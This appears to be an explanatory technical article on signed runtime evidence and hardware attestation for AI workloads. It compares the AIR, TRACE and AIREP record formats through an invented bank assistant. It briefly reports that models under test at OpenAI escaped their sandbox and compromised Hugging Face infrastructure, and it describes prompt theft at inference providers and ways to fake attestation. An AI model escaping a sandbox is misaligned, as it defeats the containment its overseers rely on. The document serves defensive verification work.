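# Runtime attestation and signed evidence for AI workloads: tying each execution to its code, its policy version and its result

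## What problem do signed runtime records solve?

A signed runtime record is a statement that an AI system produces about one execution while handling a request. It lists the software that ran, the rules in force and the result, and its cryptographic signature lets other people check that nobody has altered it since. Engineers build such records from digital signatures and remote attestation, in which a processor issues a signed report of the software loaded on it. Most systems that apply these techniques to AI date from 2026, and most are previews or prototypes.

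Without signed runtime records, an outsider checking an AI system has to rely on statements from its operator, the company that runs it. The operator can provide a written policy, the configuration of its sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) and logs of past requests. The policy describes what should happen. The configuration file lists settings that may differ from the ones the machine loaded. The log comes closest to the event, but an administrator can edit it, and the program that wrote it may have had a bug. Even after reading all of this carefully, an outsider can't tell which controls were in force when a particular request came in.

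Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, separates this gap from two problems that engineers already have tools for. Authorization determines whether a client may make a given call. Observability, the practice of tracing requests through a system, shows the operator's staff what their own software reported. Neither helps an auditor or a business partner who doesn't want to take the operator's word. Siddique argues that the gap matters more since the 28 July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI agents call outside tools. Under that release any request can land on any server instance, so no single component handles a whole interaction, and it is most natural to attach evidence to each call. The essay promotes cMCP, an open-source project that produces such evidence, so Siddique is not a neutral judge of the demand for it, though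 the distinction holds regardless.

### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026). A month later OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, cited the incident in support of TRACE, a specification it had developed for runtime records. In a statement quoted in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026), the company said that written rules and sandbox settings are not enough to show "which controls remained in force" during a run.

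OPAQUE has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument still holds. A sandbox's configuration can be identical the day before an escape and the day after. OPAQUE also applies the argument to companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, because having the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) doesn't prove that the approved model ran unmodified. This doesn't show that a runtime record would have contained OpenAI's models, since a record documents controls but doesn't add any.

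Promises about data are harder still to check from outside. OpenRouter is an aggregator that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, the companies that run the models. Some providers offer Zero Data Retention, which means they don't routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). A customer who sets the Zero Data Retention flag can't see what happens to the data afterwards.

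Between July and November 2026, researchers at the industrial security company Dragos sent roughly two million prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. These planted secrets, known as canaries, appeared only in the prompt that carried them, so anyone who used one had read that prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored retention settings.

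The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Other leaks did not involve an intruder. Dragos found that a Chinese AI lab, which it did not name, had opened the planted links in over half of the test prompts that reached the lab's models. Among requests marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention, the share was about two-thirds. One router quietly forwarded part of its traffic to a marketplace of resellers. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens (the word fragments that models process) to every prompt.

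OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced the company's reaction on 22 November. It had dropped three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of the 125 lost eligibility only as a precaution, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company now requires "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores eligibility to any of them, which leaves open what would count as a good assurance.

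Canaries can reveal that a provider has been hacked, but they don't tell an ordinary customer whether their own prompts were copied. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports Dragos's judgment that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers handled those alongside the bait. Dragos could confirm copying only for prompts it had planted, and only once somebody had used the secret inside. For any other prompt that went through the same provider on the same afternoon, there is no evidence either way.

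Signed records would probably have helped with part of this. A customer could have checked whether the software that answered was the build the provider had published, and a reseller that sent requests elsewhere would have had trouble producing a matching record. Records would have helped less with the October theft. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the attacker was apparently copying traffic as it arrived, and a record made further inside the system would have looked normal.

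### A bank's assistant

Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant built on a language model. The workload is all the software that handles a request: the model, the code that serves it, their configuration and any policy engine in front of them. Every request and draft answer passes through one component, the gateway, which applies the bank's policy, a set of machine-readable rules that allow, deny or alter what goes through. Version 6 of the policy let account numbers appear in answers, but version 7, now in force, requires the gateway to redact them.

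A customer asks which account their rent comes out of, and the model drafts a reply that contains the full account number. The gateway applies policy version 7, redacts the number and returns a result envelope to the customer. The envelope holds the redacted answer, a status showing that the request completed, the policy decision ("redact") and a pointer to the evidence record. The evidence record is a signed statement of what ran in this one execution, under which policy, on what input and with what result.

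Some months later, an auditor wants to confirm that the bank followed its own rule. The bank's ordinary log has a line for the request that reads "policy 7 applied". The line may well be true, but it may also be wrong without anyone having lied. The bank could have been rolling out version 7 across ten servers, with one still applying version 6 while copying the number 7 into its log from a shared settings file. An engineer could have left a server in a debugging mode that skips the policy engine. Or somebody embarrassed by a leak could have rewritten the line afterwards. The line reads the same in every case, so the auditor cannot tell from the log which one happened.

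### Digests, signatures and trusted hardware

Cryptography offers two tools that help with this, and neither is enough without some support from the hardware.

A hash function turns data of any size into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits from a single word or an entire model file. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one character of the bank's rules gives a different one. An auditor who has a copy of the approved version 7 can compute its digest and compare it with the one in a record without the bank's help.

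A digital signature shows who issued a piece of data and that it hasn't changed since. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a record *m*, the signer typically computes its digest *H(m)* and then a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*). Anyone can run Verify(public key, *H(m)*, *s*), which succeeds only if the private key produced *s* for exactly that content. If somebody later changes "allow" to "redact" in the record, the check fails.

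A signature shows that the holder of the key signed the record, not that the record is true. If the bank's administrators hold the key, they can sign a false record as easily as a true one, or sign a new version of an old record after a complaint comes in. Signing ordinary logs therefore protects them against outsiders and careless handling, but gives very little assurance to an auditor who doubts the bank itself.

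A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or change, even with full administrator rights. When the bank starts its gateway inside a TEE, the platform computes a digest of the loaded code or configuration, called a measurement, and stores it in a protected register. Measurements can cover more than application code. *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft from the standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), also lists firmware, the operating system and the configuration of security features such as secure boot.

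The hardware can then issue a quote, a signed report of the measurements with a small field for data that the workload supplies. Anyone can check the quote's signature against the chip maker's published keys. The bank's administrators can still load a different gateway, such as one that skips redaction, but the altered code has a different digest, so its measurement doesn't match the approved one. The auditor also needs proof that the key used to sign the bank's evidence records was created inside the measured workload, which engineers call key binding. Without it, an administrator could show a valid quote and sign the records with some other key.

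According to Siddique, this arrangement reduces the number of parties that an auditor or other outsider has to trust. They must still trust the chip maker and the firmware underneath the TEE.

The hardware also has to be in use. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped was apparently Phala, which says it runs models only inside TEEs and offers attestation as proof that it follows its zero-retention policy. (OpenRouter had not named the three as of 1 December, though its announcement links to an incident report from Phala.) Miller writes that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. For that server, customers had only Phala's word that the service was TEE-based.

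### Who judges the evidence

To read a quote, someone has to know which chip maker's keys to check, which firmware versions have known vulnerabilities and which digest belongs to the approved gateway. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) divides the work among three roles. The attester, which in the example is the machine that runs the bank's gateway, produces information about itself. The verifier appraises that information. The relying party, which in the example is the auditor, uses the verifier's judgment to decide whether to trust the attester.

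RFC 9334 distinguishes the Evidence a verifier receives from the Attestation Result it issues. The attester supplies the Evidence, such as a quote with its measurements. The quote doesn't show whether those measurements are good. The Attestation Result is the verifier's conclusion, for instance that the quote came from genuine hardware and that the gateway's digest matches the release the bank had approved. Two verifiers can reach different conclusions from the same quote if one accepts last year's firmware and the other doesn't. The same quote can also pass in March and fail in June if researchers publish a flaw in the chip in between. An auditor can repeat the judgment later only if they have kept the Evidence.

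The RFC and the bank use some of the same terms differently. The RFC's appraisal policies specify which measurements the verifier should accept, and are unrelated to version 7 of the bank's policy and its account numbers. Evidence in the RFC describes only the attester, while an evidence record also covers one request and its answer.

If the bank runs the verifier and sends the auditor a certificate marked "passed", the auditor is still relying on the bank's word. The auditor can instead hire an independent verifier or check the quote personally, using the chip maker's keys and a list of approved digests. Somebody has to vouch for that list too, and if it comes from the bank, the auditor has to ask how the bank chose it.

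In one of RFC 9334's examples, a bank's backend may turn away another machine if nobody has established that the machine is in good condition. The backend is the relying party, and it decides before anything happens, based on the machine's general condition. But the auditor asks months later about one answer to one customer. A quote taken when the gateway started can show that the right code was loaded, but it contains nothing about the customer's request, which had not yet arrived.

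### The auditor's three questions

For that one redacted answer, the auditor would ask:

1. What ran? The auditor wants to know which model, serving code, gateway and configuration handled this request, and whether the bank had approved them.
2. Under which rules? The log's "7" is only a label, and the auditor needs to know that the gateway applied the approved edition of version 7 to this request.
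3. What was returned? The record has to describe the answer that the customer received, with the account number already blanked out, and not an earlier draft or a later correction.

The evidence of the code, policy and result has to concern the same execution. If a bank produced a genuine attestation quote from Monday, an approved policy file from Tuesday and a properly redacted answer from Wednesday, an auditor still would not know whether the attested software had applied that policy to the request behind the answer.

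## What should a runtime evidence record contain?

The simplest way to tie the code, the policy and the answer to the same execution is to put all three in one record and sign it once. The auditor's three questions determine most of the fields.

To show what ran, the record needs a digest of the model and a measurement of the software around it. These can distinguish two builds that have the same name, although names are easier to read. The record also needs a link to the hardware-signed quote, because a program can write any measurement into its own record.

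To establish "under which rules" the request was handled, the record needs a digest of the policy, the gateway's decision on the request, and whether the gateway was enforcing the policy or only noting what it would have done. To establish "what was returned", a digest of the answer is enough as long as somebody has kept the text. The record also needs a digest of the request, since otherwise the bank could claim that the answer was given to a different request. It should include an identifier so that the result envelope can point to it, and a time so that the auditor can determine which policy version should have been in force.

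Three formats that appeared in 2026 have most of these fields between them, but none has all of them.

### AIR: one receipt for one answer

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, specifies a record for a single inference: one model inside one TEE handles one request, and the workload signs one receipt. AIR is an individual's draft, not an IETF standard, and Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has built a demonstration version. A typical receipt is smaller than a kilobyte. The draft's word for a field is "claim", and it defines 16 required claims and 2 optional ones:

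- Identity: the issuer's name, a 16-byte identifier unique to the receipt, and the address of the AIR specification.
- Model: a name, a version label and a SHA-256 digest of the model's files. An optional claim states how the workload computed the digest, for example from a single weights file or from a list of several files.
- Request and response: one SHA-256 digest for each.
- Platform: the measurements, a digest of the attestation document (which on Intel's hardware is the quote), a security mode and the peak memory use.
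- Policy: a version label.
- Time and order: when the inference finished, how many milliseconds it took, and a sequence number that starts again whenever the workload restarts. The optional claim here is a nonce, a random value that the party checking the receipt supplies beforehand. Finding it in the receipt shows that party that the receipt is not an old one.

This covers the bank's model and answer well, but it has a few limits. The model digest identifies the model's files, but operators often quantize a model (store its weights at lower precision to save memory), so the model that runs can differ numerically from those files. A receipt also covers only the main processor's TEE. If the model runs on a graphics chip with its own protections, the draft forbids presenting the receipt as evidence about that chip.

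The policy claim is much weaker. It is free text, such as "policy-2026.02", and Tsyrulnikov marks it as informational. An auditor who reads "7" there learns little more than the bank's ordinary log already showed, except that the label is now signed. AIR also has no claim for the gateway's decision. It covers only successful inferences, and Tsyrulnikov refers readers to a separate draft for refusals.

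The security mode is either "production" or "evaluation". A verifier must never count "production" in the workload's favour, because a workload could report it falsely. The claim is useful only for letting a verifier set up for production reject receipts that a test system has correctly marked "evaluation". According to Tsyrulnikov, an IETF working group dropped an earlier claim in which devices rated their own security, because such a rating proves nothing.

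### Which claims can anyone confirm?

The same problem affects most of the receipt's 18 claims. The signature covers all of them, but it proves only that the workload made them. Tsyrulnikov therefore sorts the claims into three trust classes. A self-asserted claim is backed only by the workload's signature. An externally corroborable claim is one that somebody can confirm against a file, text or value they already hold. An attestation-corroborable claim becomes meaningful once a verifier has checked the attestation document and compared the claim with it.

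| Claim in an AIR receipt | Trust class | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer, model name, model version | Self-asserted | Nothing; the operator chooses the text |
| Policy version | Self-asserted | Nothing; the operator chooses the label |
| Time of completion | Self-asserted | Nothing; it comes from the workload's clock |
| Sequence number | Self-asserted | Nothing |
| Security mode | Self-asserted | Nothing |
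| Model digest | Externally corroborable | The digest of the approved model files |
| Request digest | Externally corroborable | The text of the request |
| Response digest | Externally corroborable | The text of the answer |
| Nonce | Externally corroborable | The original value, which only the party that supplied it can vouch for |
| Digest of the attestation document | Attestation-corroborable | The document itself |
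| Measurements | Attestation-corroborable | The registers in the document, after checking its signature |

Twelve of the 18 claims are self-asserted, so the bank's server that applied policy version 6 but logged version 7 could put version 7 in the receipt too, with a valid signature. The timestamp can also be wrong. On Amazon's Nitro platform, the TEE takes its time from the host machine, so if the host's clock ran a day slow, an answer could be dated before version 7 came into force.

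The workload copies the measurements into the receipt and signs them with its own key, so they are no more trustworthy than the policy label until a verifier compares them with the attestation document. They are the easiest claims to misread because they look like hardware evidence.

An outside party needs a copy of the response to verify its digest. The customer can use the answer on their phone, but an auditor would need a copy from the customer or the bank.

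### TRACE: the policy and the tools

*TRACE*, the AgenTrust specification that OPAQUE promoted after the Hugging Face breach, covers the policy much more fully. Its June 2026 developer preview includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The subject field identifies the workload using SPIFFE, a standard naming scheme for software services. The model field gives the provider, name, version and a digest of the weights, and the runtime field gives the type of TEE and its measurement.

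The policy field contains the version label and a digest of the whole bundle of policy files. An auditor can compare the digest with the approved bundle, but the digest alone doesn't tie the policy to the execution.

The policy field also includes an enforcement mode. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes three modes for cMCP, the gateway that generates TRACE records. In enforcing mode, the gateway returns an error instead of forwarding a forbidden call. In advisory mode, it logs the denial but lets the call through. In silent mode, it evaluates the policy but neither logs nor blocks anything. Suppose the bank's gateway worked the same way and an engineer had left it in advisory mode. The record would have the right measurement and the digest of the approved version 7, but customers would still have received their full account numbers. This mistake is plausible because, although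 cMCP defaults to enforcing mode, its quick-start configuration sets advisory mode to make a first trial easier.

Other fields describe data and tools. The data class is "confidential" in the sample. The tool transcript contains a digest of the agent's tool calls and the number of calls, which is three in the sample. In the newer version 0.2, cMCP adds an entry for each call with the tool's name, the data class and the policy decision.

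The build provenance field shows where the software came from by naming the build system and giving a level on SLSA, a scale for how well a build process resists tampering. An auditor can use a measurement to confirm that the gateway matches a certain digest, but not to learn how the code behind that digest was built.

The appraisal field contains a verifier's address and its conclusion, which is "affirming" in the TRACE sample. RFC 9334 separates such conclusions from the evidence that supports them, so AIR leaves them out of the receipt. The verifier does not separately sign the appraisal in the TRACE sample, so an auditor would do better to get the conclusion directly from the verifier or repeat the check.

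AgenTrust describes each field of a TRACE record as independently verifiable, but by Tsyrulnikov's sorting some are not, since nobody can recompute a label such as "confidential". In the sample record, the timestamp corresponds to 23 June 2025, while the link to a public registry contains a date in June 2026. This is surely a mistake in the sample file, but a signature would verify whether or not the date it covers was correct.

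TRACE is weakest at showing an auditor what the answer was. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), which agreed in August to host the specification, a record binds together the runtime environment, software, policies, data classifications and tool usage. Neither that list nor the sample record includes a digest of the request or the answer. cMCP also issues one signed record per session by default, and Siddique notes that operators have to configure it to get one per call. A session record could show that the bank's gateway had the right policy loaded all morning, but not what a particular customer read on their screen.

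### AIREP: four stages, four records

Suppose the bank now lets the assistant make payments as well as answer questions, and a customer asks it to pay £900 in rent. The policy engine approves the payment, the gateway sends an instruction to the payments system, the payments system moves the money, and somebody sees the new balance. A log line that reads "payment approved" could refer to any of these steps, and the later ones might have failed.

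Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, keeps the steps apart by giving each its own signed record:

- A Decision records what the policy engine decided about an input and on what basis. The outcome is one of six: release, block, defer, redact, escalate to a human, or kill.
- A Control records what happened to the instruction: somebody dispatched it, somebody received it, or delivery failed. It also shows whether the report comes from the sender or the receiver.
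- An Execution is the executor's own account of the action, with the outcome "executed", "failed" or "suppressed".
- An Effect records what an observer saw afterwards, and whether that observer was independent of the executor.

A Decision to release the payment is not evidence that the payments system received anything, and a sender's report of dispatch doesn't count as the receiver's report of receipt. If the bank has no Execution record, AIREP's checking software reports missing evidence rather than treating the payment as completed or failed.

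Splitting the records also lets an auditor compare the authorized action with the reported one. The Control contains a digest of the action that the bank authorized, and the Execution contains a digest of the action that the payments system reported carrying out. If a bug changed £900 to £9,000 between authorization and execution, the digests would differ. If the digests match, the two reports agree, though the money may still not have moved.

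Each record also has a scope field, where its producer lists what the record covers and what it doesn't. The signature prevents anyone else from expanding the scope later, but it doesn't guarantee that the producer described it accurately.

Abak mapped the AIREP format onto the approval code of Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, and produced 31 separate records from eleven invented scenarios. The scenarios included an approval that never led to an instruction, an instruction that never led to an action, and an action that differed from the authorized one. The format can express these differences, but it remains experimental, and Nous Research had no part in the exercise.

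AIREP also has gaps for the bank's purposes. Hardware attestation is outside its core, so a record can refer to an attestation quote but doesn't have to. A Decision must state its policy basis, but not the exact edition of the policy, and Abak warns against treating a valid record as a way to re-run the old decision. Even at AIREP's highest assurance level, where an independent witness has signed the latest entry in a chain of records, Abak says the real-world truth of a record is "not established".

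### Why the bytes matter

A digest depends on exact bytes, and the same information can take many forms as bytes. In JSON, the text format that most web software uses, these two lines mean the same thing:

```
{"policy":"7","decision":"redact"}
{"decision": "redact", "policy": "7"}
```

The two lines have different digests. If the bank's gateway signs the first line and the auditor's software rebuilds the record as the second, the signature check fails even though nobody has changed anything.

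Deterministic encoding solves this by allowing only one way to write any given content. AIREP and cMCP use canonical JSON (RFC 8785), which fixes the field order, spacing and number format. AIR requires deterministic CBOR, a compact binary format that also fixes the field order.

Repeated fields are more dangerous. If a record contains `"decision":"allow"` and later `"decision":"redact"`, some JSON software keeps the first value and some keeps the last. The signature is valid in both cases, so two auditors could read different decisions from the same record. AIR and AIREP both require verifiers to reject duplicates. AIREP's verifiers must check the raw text for them, because ordinary JSON software discards one of the values when it loads the record.

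For a Decision record *R*, AIREP's digest is

SHA-256("AIREP/0.2/hash/decision" ‖ newline ‖ canonical JSON of *R*),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Before this step the software takes out the digest and signature fields, since a digest can't include itself. The label at the front gives each type of record a different digest, so nobody can relabel a Decision as an Execution and keep the old digest.

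Without this level of detail, a developer can follow the specification and still produce signatures that fail verification, as happened with AIREP version 0.1.2. Emek Can Doğru independently wrote a program to produce records under that version and found that the specification allowed more than one plausible reading of which bytes to sign. The official verifiers implemented one reading and rejected signatures that followed the others. Version 0.2 specifies exactly which bytes to sign.

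Formats also differ on how a verifier should handle a field it doesn't recognize. Most web software ignores unknown fields, which is risky in evidence. If the bank's gateway added the field `"policy_engine":"bypassed"` while an engineer was debugging the gateway, a verifier that ignored unknown fields would accept the record as normal. AIR therefore has a closed set of claims, and a verifier must reject any receipt that contains any other claim.

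AIR's fields are closed, so nobody can extend it without a new version of the specification. If the bank added the policy digest that AIR lacks, every conforming verifier would reject its receipts. AIREP's core fields are closed too, but it has a separate area, called profiles, for additions. A verifier that doesn't support a profile reports it as not evaluated.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), by contrast, lets any program add fields to its format. The format is meant to combine logs from many different agent products into one structure, and a closed list of fields would mean discarding information. That makes sense for an archive, but a verifier then has to decide for itself which unknown fields matter.

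### A digest doesn't hide a guessable value

AIR and AIREP store digests of the text, which keeps records small but does not guarantee privacy. Although nobody can reverse SHA-256 to recover a message, anyone with the record can guess the message, compute its digest and see whether it matches.

Suppose the bank added a digest of the model's original draft to the record to prove that its gateway had removed something. The draft read "Your rent comes out of account" followed by eight digits. Anyone who has seen the redacted answer knows every word except the number, and eight digits allow only 100 million possibilities. An ordinary laptop can try them all within a minute, so the digest would reveal the number that version 7 of the policy requires the gateway to redact.

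Short answers have the same problem. If the only plausible replies are "Your loan payment is overdue" and "Your loan payment is up to date", two guesses are enough to find the right one.

The usual remedy is a salt, a random value that the software joins to the text before hashing:

*d* = SHA-256(salt ‖ text).

A secret 16-byte salt makes the search infeasible, because there are 2^128 possible salts for every guess at the text. The bank gives the salt to the auditor, who can then check the text as before. If the salt has a fixed length, the bank also can't find another salt that makes a different answer match, because there is no known practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

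With salting, however, the customer can no longer confirm the digest from the answer alone, and if the bank loses the salt, nobody can confirm it. Tsyrulnikov allows salting and notes this change in trust class, but leaves it to later specifications to say how authorized verifiers get the salt. The draft suggests using either the nonce or a random value that the issuer keeps back. The nonce seems a poor choice because an AIR receipt contains it in plain view, so anyone who can read the digest can also read the salt. The random value doesn't have this problem. Abak is more restrictive and warns against quietly putting salted digests into AIREP's standard fields, because other software would treat them as plain SHA-256.

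An observer can also learn from records without guessing their contents. A workload signs all its AIR receipts with the same key, so an observer who collects them can link them to one another and use their times and sequence numbers to estimate how busy the assistant was. Changing keys regularly makes this harder, but every new key needs its own attestation.

Birkholz and colleagues accept much more exposure. Their records contain whole messages, tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning, partly because some of the rules they reviewed call for logs that can be used to audit prompts. An investigator who wants to understand why an agent did something needs the text, which a digest doesn't contain. They also warn that the messages may contain personal data and that access to the logs needs controls. It probably makes sense for the bank to keep the conversations in an encrypted archive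 and put only salted digests in the evidence record. The archive can then follow the bank's deletion rules, while the record stays small enough to share.

### The bank's record

The table below shows a complete record for the redacted answer, using fields from all three formats. The values are invented and the digests shortened. In this example, the model and its serving code run in the same TEE as the gateway. If the bank rented the model from another company, the model digest would be only an unverified claim by that company.

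| Field | Value | Found in | Could the record drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | 7c1e…a4 | AIR, AIREP | No; the result envelope points to it |
| Format version | bank-evidence-1 | All three | No; a reader needs it to decode the rest |
| Time | 3 June 2026, 09:12:40 UTC | AIR, TRACE | No; it determines which policy version was due |
| Issuer | The bank's assistant service | AIR, TRACE | Yes; the signing key identifies the workload |
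| Model name and version | assistant-lm 3.2 | AIR, TRACE | Yes; the digest is more exact |
| Model digest | 5d90…1b | AIR, TRACE | No |
| Measurement of gateway, serving code and configuration | e81b…77 | AIR, TRACE | Yes, if the auditor can get the quote |
| Digest of the quote | 0fa3…c9 | AIR | No |
| Policy label | 7 | AIR, TRACE | Yes; the digest is more exact |
| Policy digest | b46c…02 | TRACE | No |
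| Enforcement mode | enforcing | TRACE | No |
| Policy decision | redact | AIREP, cMCP's newer records | No |
| Request digest, salted | 93e7…5f | AIR and AIREP, unsalted | No |
| Response digest, salted | c20d…e8 | AIR and AIREP, unsalted | No |
| Sequence number | 4118 | AIR, AIREP | Yes |
| Processing time and peak memory | 640 ms, 2100 MB | AIR | Yes |
| Nonce | None; the customer's app sent none | AIR | Yes |
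| Data class | confidential | TRACE | Yes |
| Build provenance | The bank's build server, SLSA level 2 | TRACE | Yes, if the auditor has a list of approved digests |
| Appraisal | affirming | TRACE | Yes; the auditor can repeat the check |
| Scope | Covers the returned answer, not the account lookup | AIREP | Yes |
| Signature | 64 bytes | All three | No |

Half of the 22 fields could be removed, including the measurement, even though the record is supposed to show what ran. The hardware-signed quote contains the same measurement, and the auditor can use the quote's digest in the record to identify which quote to fetch. A copy of the measurement in the record is convenient, but the auditor has to compare it with the quote anyway.

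The policy decision stays in the record because no other field shows what the gateway did with this request. Without it, the auditor couldn't tell whether the gateway had redacted the number or the model had blanked it out by itself with the policy engine switched off.

Most engineers would also keep some of the optional fields. People reading a record want to see a version number such as "7" before they compare digests, and a gap in the sequence numbers is an easy way to notice that a record may be missing.

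None of the three formats, as they stand, would give the bank all of the other 11 fields. AIR lacks the policy digest, enforcement mode and decision, and its verifiers would reject a receipt that included them. The TRACE sample has no fields for the request or the answer. The bank could add the quote digest, policy digest and enforcement mode to AIREP as its own profile, but it would have to persuade the auditor to install software that supports the profile.

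## How does attestation tie a record to a particular workload?

The signature at the end of the bank's record shows only that somebody signed it with a particular private key. To conclude that the approved gateway signed it, the auditor needs a link between that key and the measured software. The server creates this link when it starts:

1. The platform measures the software as it loads and stores the results in registers.
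2. The gateway, now running inside the TEE, generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in the TEE's memory.
3. The gateway passes the public key to the hardware, which copies it into the quote's data field.
4. The hardware signs the quote. This signature covers the measurements and the public key together.
5. From then on, the gateway signs every evidence record with the private key.

Software can add to the registers in step 1 but can't overwrite them. When a new component loads, the platform replaces the register's value with

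new value = *H*(old value ‖ digest of the component),

so the final value depends on everything that loaded, and in what order. An administrator who loads an unapproved module can't put the earlier value back without restarting the server.

In step 3, the hardware doesn't check what it copies, so it would also sign a quote that contained the public key of an administrator's laptop. The approved gateway never submits such a key, and a gateway that did would have a different measurement. Somebody therefore has to read the approved source code and confirm that it generates its own key and has no function for exporting it. *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)*, an IETF draft (Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), requires the key to originate and stay inside the attested environment, and adds a field for properties of the key, such as whether anyone can extract it.

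If the gateway skipped step 3, the bank could cheat and still pass every check. It could collect a genuine quote from the approved gateway running on an idle server, while a modified gateway answered customers and signed the records with its own key. The quote and the signatures would both verify, but nothing would connect them. Reddy and colleagues call this a key substitution attack in their draft on the keys behind server certificates, where the same gap exists.

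Step 5 mainly saves time. The gateway could request a new quote for every answer, but a hardware attestation is slow compared with an ordinary signature. According to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which describes a design for AI computations that involve several parties, one quote per inference would account for most of the system's overhead. The design therefore attests a signing key once and signs everything afterwards with that key.

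If the gateway keeps the private key only in memory, the key disappears at every restart, and the next start produces a new key and a new quote. The bank then has to keep one quote for each start of each server.

### Two places to put the public key

AIR, the receipt format from the previous section, defines steps 3 and 4 for two platforms. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the workload puts its 32-byte public key in the attestation document's user_data field, and Amazon's security module then signs the whole document. A verifier checks the document against Amazon's root certificate and compares the key in user_data with the key that verifies the receipt.

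Intel's TDX has a 64-byte field called REPORTDATA. The public key would fit, but Tsyrulnikov wants the quote to cover more than the key, so the workload fills the field with a SHA-512 digest, which is exactly 64 bytes long. The digest covers these inputs, in this order:

| Input | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Label for this use, "cyntrisec-tdx-envelope-v2" | 4 + 25 |
| Platform name, for example "gcp-cs-tdx" | 4 + 10 |
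| Protocol version | 4 |
| Public key for the encrypted connection | 4 + 32 |
| Public key for signing receipts | 4 + 32 |
| Session nonce | 4 + 32 |
| Flag for an optional digest of further platform evidence | 1, or 1 + 32 |

Without the optional digest, this comes to 156 bytes. The "4 +" in most rows is a length prefix, which gives the length of the next input. Without prefixes, a label "ab" followed by a name "c" would produce the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc", so two different sets of inputs would have the same digest. As in AIREP, the label distinguishes this digest from others. A verifier receives the inputs separately, recomputes the digest and rejects the quote if REPORTDATA differs.

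Tsyrulnikov's company has built the full check only for Nitro. Its TDX demonstration produces one quote from start-up, which the receipt refers to, and another that contains the signing key. AIR requires the receipt to refer to the same document that contains the key, so an outsider can treat those TDX receipts only as signed log entries. Tsyrulnikov lists the missing part as future work.

### Why the key signs nothing else

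AIR forbids the workload from using the attested key for anything except receipts, because other uses could let someone trick the workload into signing a fake receipt. Suppose the bank's gateway also used the key to log in to other services, by signing a random challenge from each service. A dishonest service could send the bytes of an invented receipt as its challenge. The gateway would sign them, and the service would have a valid receipt for an answer that never existed.

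*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is less strict than AIR. This public draft, from two companies and the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lets the key that signs status reports also serve as the server's key for TLS, the protocol behind encrypted web connections. The current version of TLS puts fixed text in front of whatever it signs, so a TLS signature is unlikely to be mistaken for a signed status report. But an auditor would have to establish this again for every additional use of the key, which AIR's rule makes unnecessary.

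### Checking the quote

The auditor starts by getting the quote from the bank and confirming that its digest matches the one in the record. The platform check then has seven steps:

1. Vendor certificates: The quote's signature must lead, through a chain of certificates, to the chip maker's public root.
2. Key: The public key in the quote must be the one that verifies the evidence record.
3. Register comparison: If the record contains copies of the measurements, each copy must equal the register in the quote, byte for byte.
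4. Required registers: Every register that the auditor needs in order to identify the software must be present.
5. Debug mode: It must be off, because a TEE in debug mode doesn't keep its memory private from the host.
6. Firmware: The version must be current, with no known flaw that has led the vendor to revoke it.
7. Approved values: The measurements must belong to software that the auditor accepts.

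Verification has to continue after the third step, because a match there shows only that the gateway copied its own measurements correctly, and an unapproved gateway can do that too.

The first step may involve parties other than the chip maker. Spina and colleagues distinguish a chain that ends directly at the chip maker's root from one in which a cloud provider checks the hardware report and issues its own signed token. The auditor then has to trust the cloud provider as well. In another arrangement, the chip maker runs the checking service, so the auditor relies on it both to make the hardware and to operate the online service. The draft does not rank these arrangements, but it requires operators to disclose which one they use.

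The last step is to connect a measurement such as e81b…77 to source code, since the measurement alone doesn't show what the code does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes TEEs for services that route requests between AI models, warns that attestation establishes which code is running but not whether it is harmless. The auditor therefore needs reviewed source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets the same bytes. They could then compile the bank's gateway and check whether its measurement is also e81b…77.

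AIR adds a defence against replay, in which someone presents an old receipt as a new one. A verifier must either supply a nonce before the inference or keep a list of the receipt identifiers it has already received. An auditor who arrives months later can't have supplied a nonce, so they would need the list.

### When the registers leave out the application

The fourth step matters most on TDX, where different registers describe different layers of software. AIR requires every receipt to include MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1, which describe the platform. It makes RTMR2 and RTMR3 optional, although RTMR2 often covers the software that runs containers (packaged applications) and RTMR3 often covers the workload itself.

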